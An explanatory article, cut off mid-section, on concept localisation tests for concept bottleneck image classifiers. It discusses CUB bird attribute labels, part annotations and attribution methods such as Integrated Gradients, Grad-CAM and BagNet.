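# Testing Whether Image Classifiers Locate Named Attributes on the Right Part of an Image

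## What a concept localisation test asks

A concept localisation test checks whether an image classifier's score for a named visual attribute comes from the part of the picture that the name refers to. Take a photograph of a small bird perched side-on on a branch. Its wing is yellow, its cap is black, and leaves hide its legs. A classifier processes the photograph and outputs a species, and along with the species it outputs 0.93 for "wing colour: yellow". The wing is indeed yellow, so the score is right. The test asks whether the yellow wing produced it. (The bird is imaginary, as are the numbers attached to it from here on.)

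An attribute concept, or concept for short, is a named visual property tied to a part of an object, such as "wing colour: yellow", "hooked bill" or "striped belly". Most of the research uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) presented in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of 15 body parts, so a researcher can look up both whether the wing is yellow and where it is.

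### From image to concepts to class

The classifiers under test are mostly concept bottleneck models (CBMs). The idea of predicting attributes first and the class from the attributes goes back at least to work on faces and animals in 2009, which ordinary neural networks soon overtook in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived it with modern networks. Their design has two stages. A large network $g$ takes the image $x$ and outputs a list $c$ with one number per concept, the concept scores. A second and usually much simpler predictor $f$ takes that list and outputs the class $y$:

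$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; c \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; y$$

The model has a bottleneck because $f$ has no access to the photograph. Anything in the picture that influences the predicted species has to pass through $c$. For CUB, Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts, so the model reduces each photograph to 112 numbers before predicting a species.

Training requires photographs with concept labels as well as class labels. For each concept, a loss function penalises $g$ when the score differs from the label, which is 1 if the bird has the attribute and 0 if it does not. The loss has no term for location, so a score of 0.93 for yellow wings on a yellow-winged bird gives the same loss whichever pixels the score came from.

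The extra labelling gives users access to the attribute scores inside the model. A birder can inspect $c$ to see which attributes led to the predicted species. The birder can also replace a wrong score with the correct value and let $f$ recompute the class, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. They note that an intervention changes a number inside the model, not the wing of a real bird.

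### How a right score can come from the wrong place

Suppose that in the training photographs every yellow-winged species also has a black cap, and no other species has one. Then $g$ could give a high score either when the wing is yellow or when the cap is black. These two rules agree on every training photograph, so the loss is the same for both. Which one the network learns depends on which feature it can detect more easily, and a black cap may well be easier to detect than a folded wing in shadow. The network could also learn a mixture of the two that depends slightly on body shape.

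Testing on new photographs of the same species does not reveal the problem, because the same caps and wings occur together in those photographs too. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed.

Real correlations between bird parts are looser than this, but there are many of them. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) gives the example of a throat-colour score that draws on a patch of wing, which satisfies the training loss as long as the patch predicts throat colour well enough. Before modern CBMs, Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) had already complained in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* that attribute learners were "prone to learning the wrong thing", meaning properties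 that merely accompany the attribute in the training samples. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) attributes much of the problem to the labels, because when several concepts always occur together, training gives the model no clear signal about which features belong to which concept.

The problem is worse on CUB because CBMs usually train on class-level labels, which are identical for every photograph of a species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model could then get every concept right by recognising the species and looking up its attributes. It would be inferring wing colour from species, the reverse of the order shown in the diagram.

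Whether this is a fault depends, I think, on what the score is for. If it estimates the bird's probable wing colour, it can draw on anything in the picture. When the wing is out of sight, the cap is decent evidence, and a human birder would guess the same way. But the case for CBMs as models that people can check requires the score to record what is visible on the wing, so it can't be based on the cap. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) consider the objection that such guesses are reasonable and reject it. Their example is a "red fruit" score that in fact follows the presence of a fruit bowl. The score may be accurate on most photographs, but nobody can then explain the prediction "cherry" by pointing to red fruit.

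If a bird has a brown wing and a black cap, and the model again outputs 0.93 for "wing colour: yellow", a birder who reads the score as a judgement of wing colour will probably suppose that the model misjudged the colour in bad light, and will look for the fault in the wrong place. Correcting the score, by setting yellow to 0 and brown to 1, is riskier still. $f$ was trained on the outputs of $g$, in which a low yellow score went with the absence of a black cap, so the correction pushes the prediction towards species without black caps, although the cap is in plain view. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument in general terms, and it is strongest where $f$ was trained on the outputs of $g$. Koh and colleagues also built an "independent" version, in which $f$ is trained on the human labels. In that version a corrected value at least means what it meant in training, though the uncorrected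 scores may still follow the wrong evidence.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define intervention harm in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* as an increase in the model's expected error in predicting the class when concepts are corrected. They focus particularly on partial corrections, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and a user will seldom check more than a few.

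### The test in five steps

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, state that a CBM's wing concept ought to correspond to the wing of the bird in the image. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned that expectation into a numerical test. For the yellow wing, such a test works as follows.

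1. Choose a concept that belongs to one part. "Wing colour: yellow" qualifies. "Size: small" does not, because the evidence for it is the whole bird and there is no wrong place on the bird for the score to come from.
2. Find the annotated part. A part annotation is a human label that gives the part's position in the image as a point, a box or a mask (an outline filled in pixel by pixel). Here the name of the concept picks out the wing.
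3. Produce a concept map, a heat map over the image that is meant to show which regions produced the concept score. Some models yield one by construction. For the rest, researchers use an attribution method, a calculation that estimates how much each region contributed.
4. Compare the map with the part. Huang and colleagues take the map's highest point, centre a box of fixed size on it and check whether the box covers the annotated part. Agreement between map and part on one image is localisation.
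5. Repeat this over many images that contain the concept, and average. Consistent localisation is localisation that holds across them.

The second step involves an implicit decision about which region belongs to the concept. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a minimal set of features that fully predicts the concept. In the imaginary dataset, where wings and caps always vary together, the pixels of the cap would meet that definition as well as the pixels of the wing. Statistics alone cannot determine which region is the right one, so the test relies on the part annotation, which reflects what people mean by "wing colour".

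Step five greatly reduces the effect of chance by using several hundred photographs of birds flying, preening and facing either way. If the wing takes up 30% of the bird's outline, a peak placed at random on the bird lands on the wing in about three photographs out of ten, and one of those three could easily become the illustration in a paper. Even with many photographs, a map that always peaked at the middle of the bird would do rather well on wing concepts, which is one reason to test bill and tail concepts on the same model.

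### Four claims that need separate evidence

From a good result on such a test it is a short slide to the statement that the model identifies the species by its yellow wing. At least four claims lie along the way:

- Correct prediction: the concept score agrees with the label.
- Localisation: the concept map falls on the named part.
- Dependence: the score changes when someone removes or alters the evidence in the named part, and changes less when they do the same to other regions.
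- Named use: the class decision uses the score as its name suggests.

Each of them can hold while the next one fails, as three versions of the imaginary classifier illustrate.

The version that has learned to score caps predicts correctly without localising. It outputs 0.93 for the yellow-winged bird, and its concept accuracy is perfect as long as yellow wings and caps occur together, but its concept map is strongest over the head instead of the wing.

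In another version, the map consistently peaks on the wing across photographs. A researcher digitally repaints the wing brown, runs the model again and gets 0.91. Repainting the cap instead lowers the score to 0.20. The map points to the wing, but the score barely depends on the wing's colour. This can happen because many concept maps mark positions in a grid of features deep inside the network. By that depth, the features stored at the wing's position can already contain information from all over the bird. Here the model takes its score from the wing's position, but the features it uses there carry information about the cap. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, call this visual metonymy, after the figure of speech, because one element of an object comes to stand for the whole. Their example is a model trained on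 birds whose beak colour and leg colour tend to occur together, so that the features of one part encode the colour of the other.

Ordinary photographs rarely separate the two sources of evidence, so tests for dependence usually use altered pictures. In *SUB*, for instance, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated images of known species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

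Now suppose the score for yellow wings depends on the wing exactly as it should. Painting the wing brown lowers the score to 0.05, and painting anything else doesn't change it. Two species in the dataset have yellow wings, one plain and the other with a white bar. $g$ outputs 0.97 for the plain wing and 0.88 for the barred one. Anyone reading these scores will take both to mean "yellow", but $f$ has learned to use the difference to tell the two species apart. If a birder confirms that a barred wing is yellow and raises its score to 1, a correct identification may become a wrong one. Named use fails here because the decision used the colour score to detect the wing's pattern, even though all the evidence came from the wing.

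Saralajew and colleagues count such hidden variation within the scores as one way a class decision can rest on information that the concepts do not express. The other way is for information to bypass the scores, which can happen in concept embedding models, a variant that passes $f$ a vector for each concept and not only a number. A strict CBM rules out this second route. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the bottleneck as a condition of independence, in which $x$ provides no further information about $y$ once $c$ is known. The barred wing example fully satisfies this condition, because the condition restricts how information reaches the class but not what the numbers on that path represent.

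The four claims also cannot be ordered so that each one implies those below it. A score can depend entirely on the wing and still be wrong, for example because $g$ scores olive as yellow. A map can miss the wing because the attribution method is poor, even though the score depends on the wing. Alshami and colleagues therefore measure spatial grounding and the leakage of class information separately from accuracy, and treat the results as a diagnostic profile of a model rather than combining them into a ranking.

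## How part and attribute labels become a ground truth

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, provided CUB's attribute labels and part positions. Researchers then combine the workers' answers by vote, filter them and regroup them, and these choices can change the same model's score by many points.

### What the annotators recorded

For each photograph, one annotator marked each of the 312 attributes as present or absent and rated their certainty in each judgement from 1 to 4. Saralajew and colleagues read a 1 as "not observable" and a 4 as "definitely". For the bird on the branch, "wing colour: yellow" would get a 4 and every leg colour a 1, because leaves hide the legs. Wah and colleagues had several workers filter the images and annotations, but each attribute label comes from a single worker. Koh and colleagues point out that these workers were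 not birding experts.

Users of the dataset differ somewhat on what the ratings mean. Ramachandram describes the codes as guess, probably, definitely and definitely with reason, which would make a 1 a guess rather than a sign that the part was not visible. The difference matters little in training, because Ramachandram reduces labels with the lowest code to zero and Saralajew and colleagues reduce them to a tenth of a full label. It matters more in testing, where someone has to choose the lowest rating at which a label counts as reliable.

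The location labels are 15 keypoints: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail, throat, and the left and right eye, leg and wing. Each keypoint has a flag for whether it is visible. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also lists one bounding box per photograph, around the whole bird. The visibility flags are recorded separately from the certainty ratings and can conflict with them. In one photograph that Saralajew and colleagues reproduce, only the bird's head is visible, yet the annotator marked attributes of the body and tail as present.

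### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Most CBM research uses a processed version of these labels. Some workers called a species' belly red while others called it rufous (reddish-brown). To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If annotators marked black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left 112.

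The cut removed a lot of what makes some birds recognisable. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) prints the full list of 112 attributes, which doesn't include red for any part of the body. The cardinal, one of the species in CUB, therefore has no concept for its most obvious feature, its red plumage. The only concept left for the eye is black, and the legs keep three colours. Ramachandram trained the same design on both sets, and species accuracy was 89.0% with 312 attributes and 82.8% with 112. Ramachandram puts the drop down to the loss of rare, distinctive attributes.

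Koh and colleagues knew that the vote was an approximation, which could be wrong when a part was hidden or when members of a species differed by sex or age. When they simulated a user correcting the model's concepts, they worked around the problem of hidden parts by setting any attribute not visible in the photograph to 0, whatever the species label. A hidden black leg could therefore count as present during training and absent during correction.

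### Where the two kinds of label disagree

Saralajew and colleagues measured how far the class-level labels match the instance-level ones. Write $a_{ij}$ for the annotator's label of concept $j$ in photograph $i$, $v_{ij}$ for the voted label that the photograph inherits from its species, and $K_t$ for the set of image-concept pairs with a certainty rating of at least $t$. Then

$$\text{Agreement}(t)=\frac{1}{|K_t|}\sum_{(i,j)\in K_t}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=v_{ij}]$$

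where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Over all pairs, agreement is about 82%. Over the pairs with the top rating, about 55% of the total, it is about 84%. Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because most attributes are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues put the average concept at about one present label to nine absent ones, so a good part of the agreement consists of pairs that both labels mark as absent.

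Saralajew and colleagues give three causes for the mismatch, one of which is that some parts are hidden. For example, if a species has black legs, the class-level label for black legs is still 1 in an image where leaves cover them. Wing and tail attributes are out of view especially often, and they show lower agreement than overall colour or size.

Majority voting can add labels for attributes a photograph doesn't show and omit labels for ones it does. If 60% of the photographs of a species show males with a black cap, the vote also labels the brown-capped females as black-capped. If 40% show a yellow wing, no photograph of the species gets that label, including the ones where the yellow is visible. Near-synonyms may make this worse. If 45% of annotators call a belly red and 40% call it rufous, neither colour reaches a majority, so the species gets neither label.

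The remaining cause is plain annotator error, as with the tail that somebody described from a photograph of a head.

It is harder to say how much each cause contributes, but voting and annotator error probably account for more of the disagreement than visibility, which Saralajew and colleagues call a primary driver of the noise. In about 65% of the conflicts, the annotator marked the concept as present and the class-level label is "absent". Hidden parts produce the opposite conflict, in which the annotator marks the concept as absent and the class-level label is "present". Conflicts caused by hidden parts should also mostly disappear at the top certainty rating, but agreement rises by only two points there.

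The smaller share of the disagreements is the problem for localisation tests, because they use photographs in which the concept is supposed to be present. This share is about 35% of the 18% disagreement, or 6% of all pairs, and in these pairs the class-level label is "present" but the annotator's label does not support it. If a fifth of all class-level labels are positive, roughly a third of the positives lack the annotator's support, and the fraction is larger if positives are rarer.

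### Full concept marks from the species alone

With class-level labels, a bird's attributes can be looked up from its species $y$ in one row of a 200-row table, $c = T[y]$. This lookup scores 100% on concepts whenever the species is right, and confusing similar species lowers the score only slightly. If a model names the right species in 8 photographs out of 10, and in the other two picks a similar species whose row differs in 10 of the 112 entries, its concept accuracy is $1 - 0.2 \times 10/112$, or about 98%.

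Koh and colleagues reported concept errors of 3.1 to 3.4% for real models, which is in this range. A model that perfectly reproduced what the annotators saw would get about 18% of the same labels wrong.

Saralajew and colleagues also tested models against the kind of label they were not trained on. A standard CBM trained on class-level labels scored 94.6% against those labels and 81.1% against instance-level labels. A lookup table of each species' attributes would score about 82% against the instance-level labels, so the model described individual photographs no better than the table would. This is consistent with the model looking up attributes by species but doesn't prove it, because noise in the annotators' labels would also lower the score of a model that detected the attributes in each photograph.

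The authors slightly overstate their case when they conclude that accuracy well above 82% is only reachable by predicting typical features that the photograph does not show. If the annotator made a mistake and the majority did not, a model that examined the wing properly would agree with the class-level label. There is some sign of this in their results. The CBM trained on instance-level labels scored 80.0% against those labels and 84.1% against the class-level ones, which it was not trained on. It may have averaged out the annotators' errors, or it may have picked up species cues despite the better labels. Each photograph had only one annotator, so there is no second label to check which explanation is right.

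Instance-level labels are still better than class-level labels for testing where the evidence is, and class-level training also tends to pull concept maps towards the head. But instance-level labels are an imperfect standard, and classifiers given nothing else identify only about 37% of the birds.

### Assigning each concept to a part

Researchers have to write their own table matching CUB's named attributes to its keypoints, which give the coordinates of bird parts. Aysel and colleagues call theirs a "best guess". Most attribute names identify the part, but the tables differ in how finely they divide the bird and in how they treat attributes that cover several parts.

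| Source | Division of the bird | Concepts assigned to parts | Treatment of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10 concept groups | Part-related concepts only | Left out |
| Saralajew and colleagues | 17 groups | 101 of 112 | Size, shape and primary colour left out |
| Aysel and colleagues | 12 body parts | 89 of 112 | Upperparts and underparts colours left out as well |
| Aniraj and colleagues | 7 regions | 248 of 312 | The same families left out |
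| Ramachandram | 12 part queries | 293 of 312 | Size and shape handled by a separate query |

(A part query is a learned vector that a model uses to search the image for one body part.)

The difference between 101 and 89 comes from 12 colour concepts for the "upperparts" and "underparts", birders' terms for roughly the top and bottom of the bird. Aysel and colleagues did not count these large areas as specific parts. Saralajew and colleagues assigned the upperparts to the back and crown keypoints, the underparts to the belly and breast, and head pattern to the crown, forehead and nape. Either decision is defensible, but a concept with two or three acceptable locations is easier to localise than one with a single location.

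Coarse regions have a similar effect. Aniraj and colleagues merged the beak, crown, eyes, forehead, nape and throat into one head region to match how the attributes group together. If a test used that region as its target, a throat-colour map that peaked on the crown would pass, whereas it would fail a test with 12 parts. Seven regions are still enough to tell whether a wing score comes from the head.

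Paired parts, such as wings, need their own rule. Saralajew and colleagues use the nearest visible keypoint, so a wing concept may match either wing. Ramachandram averages the left and right points. If a bird faces the camera with both wings visible, that average lies somewhere around the breast, so a map centered on one wing would be some distance from its target.

Concepts with no single part, such as "size: small" and "primary colour: brown", are usually left out of the location test. They still feed into the species prediction, so under Aysel and colleagues' mapping of concepts to parts, a fifth of the concepts influence the prediction but are never tested for location. CUB's bounding box could provide a weaker test by showing whether the map for primary colour stays near the bird.

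Ramachandram keeps these attributes in the model and gives size and shape, but not primary colour, a query that can draw on the whole bird. In the attribute counts, the back, belly and wing each have 15 more attributes than the ones named after them, which matches the three colour families for upperparts, underparts and the bird as a whole. The model therefore has to judge the bird's main colour from a single part. That works well enough for a plain brown bird, but would be a problem for a bird whose parts differ in colour, such as a magpie.

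### Which pairs count in a test

Most of these tests evaluate one image-concept pair at a time, such as photograph 512 with "wing colour: yellow". Saralajew and colleagues include a pair only if the concept is present, the annotator's certainty is at least 3, the model predicts the concept as present, and the keypoint is visible. About 68,000 pairs meet these criteria for their model trained on class-level labels and about 77,000 for the one trained on instance-level labels.

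In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of species with the class-level label "leg colour: black", the legs are visible in 600, and the concept map falls on a leg in 240. Localisation is 24% over all the photographs and 40% over those with visible legs. If the model predicts black legs in only 400 of those 600, and these include 220 of the 240 photographs where the map falls on a leg, localisation over the 400 is 55%, even though the model and maps are the same.

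Requiring the concept to be present excludes false alarms, such as the brown-winged bird with a black cap that gets a score of 0.93 for yellow wings. Although this bird has no yellow wing to locate, it does have a wing, and the brown color there should make the score for yellow low.

The visibility filter is fair because a model cannot locate legs hidden behind leaves, but it also discards some informative cases. If a model gives a high score to "leg colour: black" when no leg is in view, the score must depend on something other than the legs, which is clear without a heat map.

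A certainty threshold removes dubious labels, but it probably also biases the sample towards large, well-lit parts, which are easier to localise. Not every study uses one. Huang and colleagues define their score over all images that contain the concept, and they prepare their concept labels as Koh and colleagues did. They also crop each photograph to the bird's bounding box, so that small and large birds fill the same space. Cropping removes most of the background, so even a randomly placed peak is more likely to land on the right part.

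Scoring only correct predictions makes each model's test set depend on its own output. A model that predicts "yellow wing" only for the clearest wings is tested on an easier sample than one that predicts it more readily. In the comparison by Saralajew and colleagues, the two versions of the model are therefore scored on slightly different sets of pairs.

Aysel and colleagues measured the effect of a similar filter, which kept only the images whose species the model classified correctly. They studied post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to a trained network, and checked how often the concept that contributed most to the predicted species was present in the image, not whether the model located it correctly. The top concept was present in 49.3% of all test images and 55.4% of the correctly classified ones.

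### Points, boxes and masks

Keypoints are quick to annotate because each part takes one click, but they don't show how large the part is. A map that correctly peaks on the tip of a spread wing may be far from the wing's keypoint, while one that peaks on the beak instead of the eye may be very close to the eye's keypoint. Any test that uses keypoints therefore needs a tolerance around them, and a single tolerance for all parts is too strict for wings or too generous for eyes.

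A box indicates a part's size but not its shape, so a box around a long tail held at an angle contains mostly sky. A mask captures both, and it allows a stricter comparison called intersection over union, which is the area that the map and the mask share divided by the total area they cover. Aysel and colleagues say they would have preferred this measure but used points because CUB has no mask for each concept.

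Researchers can derive regions from points. Huang and colleagues combined the part locations with outlines of the whole bird for an experiment in which they blacked out parts of the bird. Aniraj and colleagues used a separate model to divide each bird into segments, then named the segments according to which keypoints usually fell inside them. This second method gives masks for thousands of photographs without additional labelling, but part of the ground truth then comes from a neural network and includes its errors.

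### Datasets beyond CUB

PACO-LVIS comes closest to what a localisation test requires. It contains photographs of everyday objects with masks for their parts, and many parts have their own attribute labels, such as colour and material. The label "red" is therefore attached to the handle of a particular mug, and researchers don't have to write a concept-to-part table. Pascal-Part and PartImageNet also have part masks, including for animals and vehicles, but no comparable attribute labels. Researchers can use them to test whether a score for "wheel" comes from the wheel, but not whether a score for "black wheel" does.

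CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and its aligned version marks five landmarks on each face: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Aniraj and colleagues assigned 32 of the attributes to eight parts and left out those that describe the whole face, such as "attractive". The landmarks cover only three of the eight parts, so "wearing hat" is assigned to a part but has no landmark to test against. Some assignments are loose, such as "rosy cheeks" to the mouth and jaw. Faces are useful for this test because hats and smiles are less correlated than the colours of a bird's head and wing.

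FunnyBirds uses no human labelling. Its birds are computer-generated cartoons built from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails, so the exact position of every part is known, and the software can redraw the same bird without its beak. However, a model that localises well on cartoons may not do so on photographs.

In medical images, a concept often has no fixed part. A fracture can be in any bone, so no table could give its location in advance. For CheXlocalize, board-certified radiologists instead outlined the visible signs of findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, on X-rays from the validation and test sets (234 and 668 images) of CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest radiographs. The outlines are far more precise than a keypoint, but they exist for well under 1% of the collection.

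## How a concept map is produced

Researchers can calculate a concept map from a trained classifier, or build the classifier so that it computes the score from a map. The choice affects the result of a localisation test, because two methods can produce quite different maps for the same score on the same photograph.

### Maps calculated from a finished model

The simplest map is the gradient of the score. For each pixel, it gives how fast the score of 0.93 for "wing colour: yellow" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Training software already computes gradients, so the map needs only one extra backward pass through the network.

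A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss strong evidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a tiny network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though changing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. In the same way, a gradient map could miss a wing that is yellow enough to push the score close to its maximum.

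Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $x'$ that contains no evidence, such as a black image, and gradually fades in the photograph $x$. Write $s_c(x)$ for the score of concept $c$ on photograph $x$. The value for pixel $i$ is then

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

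where $\alpha$ is how far the fading has gone. In words, this is the part of the score's rise from baseline to photograph that the method credits to pixel $i$. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The values for all pixels add up to $s_c(x) - s_c(x')$, a property called completeness. If the black image scores 0.02 and the bird scores 0.93, the map divides exactly 0.91 among the pixels.

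Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the score among the inputs. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, which rise from zero to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to the input that reached 1. Another method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, assigns half to each. Both maps add up to the score, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

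The baseline causes a more practical problem with bird images. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero regardless of how the network uses it. With a black baseline, a pure black cap would be blank on the map. If a classifier scores yellow wings from the black cap, as in the imaginary example, the map would omit the evidence the researcher needs to find.

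Grad-CAM works with features from deep inside the network instead of pixels. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a coarse grid, and at each position $p$ of the grid it records how strongly each of its learned patterns is present. Let $A_k(p)$ be the strength of pattern $k$ at position $p$, and $N$ the number of positions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, mostly applied the method to class scores, but it works for any output that has a gradient. For a concept score it reads

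$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad L_c(p) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much a slight increase in pattern $k$ would raise the score, averaged over the grid. The map $L_c$ shows where the network detected patterns that raise the score. Setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the concept.

These maps are coarse. In VGG-16, a common network of the time, the last grid has 14 by 14 positions, so each position corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square in a photograph 224 pixels wide. A bird's eye or leg can easily be smaller than that. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by a second map, from guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, has sharp edges. But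 guided backpropagation alone gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", so most of the information about which region belongs to which concept still comes from the coarse map.

### Maps built into the model

One built-in design compares each position with a prototype, a learned vector that represents the attribute. Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, wanted to recognise species that were absent from training by means of their attributes. If $F(p)$ is the list of all pattern strengths at position $p$ and $v_c$ is the prototype for attribute $c$, their score is

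$$s_c = \max_p \; v_c \cdot F(p)$$

The products $v_c \cdot F(p)$ over all positions $p$ form the concept map. The attribute score is the map's highest value, so the peak marks the one position that produced the score. A separate branch of the network chooses the species from features averaged over the whole image, so the map explains the attribute score but not the choice of species.

Huang and colleagues also use prototypes, but theirs have no names. A linear layer computes each concept score from the best match of every prototype. The concept map is the average of the maps of the few prototypes with the largest positive weights for that concept. This average leaves out all other prototypes, including any that lowered the score, and weights the chosen ones equally. The map reasonably summarizes where the score came from, but its values don't add up to the score.

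A map that does add up appears in Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, where the model gives every position its own score for the concept and averages them:

$$e_c(p) = w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p e_c(p)$$

Here $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned weights and a constant, and $z_c$ is the concept score before it is converted to a probability. The model has 256 positions, but suppose it had only four, and the position over the wing got 6, the head 1, the branch −1 and the leaves −2. The score would be their average, 1, with the wing position contributing 1.5, the head 0.25, the branch −0.25 and the leaves −0.5. This breakdown is exact because the model computes the score by adding these contributions.

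Many ordinary CBMs have such a map too, even if nobody designed one. They average the features over the grid first and apply the weights afterwards, but the order makes no difference:

$$w_c \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p F(p)\Big) + b_c \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \big(w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c\big)$$

This requires the concept score to be a weighted sum of the averaged features, with no further layers between them. Yan and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM then gives the positive part of $e_c(p) - b_c$, up to a constant scale factor. This is the exact breakdown with the constant and the negative evidence removed. In the four-position example, with $b_c = 0$, Grad-CAM would show the wing and the head and leave the branch and the leaves blank.

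The constant term can matter. *Probing the Probes* (2025) spreads it evenly over the positions so that the map still adds up to the score, and warns that a map without it may have the same sign everywhere. Other designs put more computation between the map and the score. *SL-CBM* (2026) produces a map for each concept with a similar set of weights, but then passes the maps through cross-attention, which mixes them with other measurements to produce the final scores, so the maps affect the scores but don't add up to them.

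### From grid positions to pixels

The averaging formula gives an exact sum over grid positions, but the features at each position usually depend on far more of the photograph than the pixels beneath it. In the ResNet networks behind many CBMs, according to Saralajew and colleagues, the area that can influence one position covers most or all of the image. In the transformer that Yan and colleagues use, every position exchanges information with every other. The researcher therefore can't treat the 1.5 from the wing position as the contribution of the wing itself, because some of it may have come from the bird's cap. Enlarging the map and laying it over the photograph hides this problem, because each value then appears to describe only the pixels it covers.

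BagNet closes the gap by keeping each position's features local. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took a standard ResNet and replaced many of its 3×3 filters, which combine neighbouring positions, with 1×1 filters, which don't. Each feature then depends only on a square patch of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. If $x_{P(p)}$ stands for the pixels in the patch at position $p$, the averaged score becomes

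$$z_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p e_c\big(x_{P(p)}\big)$$

Repainting the cap cannot change a wing patch's contribution if the patch doesn't include the cap. The sum over grid positions is therefore also a sum over pieces of the photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues adapted this design to bird concepts, scoring each concept by the highest similarity between its vector and any patch instead of by an average. Each score then comes from one 33×33 patch, about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel image. The map shows exactly which patch produced the score but can't show which pixels inside it mattered. Because only the best match counts, covering the wing would lower the score only to that of the next-best patch, which might be on the other wing.

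An exact map can reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong evidence. In Brendel and Bethge's experiments on everyday photographs, BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

Exactness reduces accuracy. With class-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues measured concept accuracy of 95.8% for an unrestricted ResNet, 90.4% with 33-pixel patches, 84.0% with 17-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches. They attribute the drop to shapes and patterns that don't fit in a small patch, but that is probably only part of the reason. A network with access to the whole bird can also raise its score against class-level labels by recognising the species, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from that rather than from detecting the attribute.

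BagNet maps also raise a doubt about the methods for finished models. Brendel and Bethge masked small patches of photographs and recorded how much the predictions of VGG-16 and several deeper networks fell. BagNet's maps identified the patches that mattered better than several popular attribution methods did, even though those methods ran on the tested networks and BagNet was a different model.

### What the first maps of bird concepts looked like

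The case against CBMs began with maps that have these uncertainties. In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs on CUB and mapped their concepts with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a photograph. For Integrated Gradients they used random noise as the baseline, which avoids the problem with black plumage. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, both when the researchers mapped solid, spotted and striped wings separately and when they averaged the three maps. The maps for "leg colour" missed the leg under all three methods.

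The result was the same whether the two halves of the model were trained together or separately. The photographs came from the training set, and the models had predicted their concepts correctly, so prediction errors can't explain the off-target maps. But the evidence consisted of a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods (another name for these attribution methods) might be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. They nonetheless conclude in their abstract that the concepts correspond to nothing meaningful in the image, which the maps can't establish if they may be wrong.

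In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured the maps' accuracy instead of judging it by eye. They calculated the distance in pixels from the highest point of each map to the keypoint of the named part, and averaged it over many photographs. Their main method for producing the maps was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score, divides it among the units of the preceding layer, and keeps dividing the shares layer by layer until it reaches the image. Its rules keep the total roughly constant.

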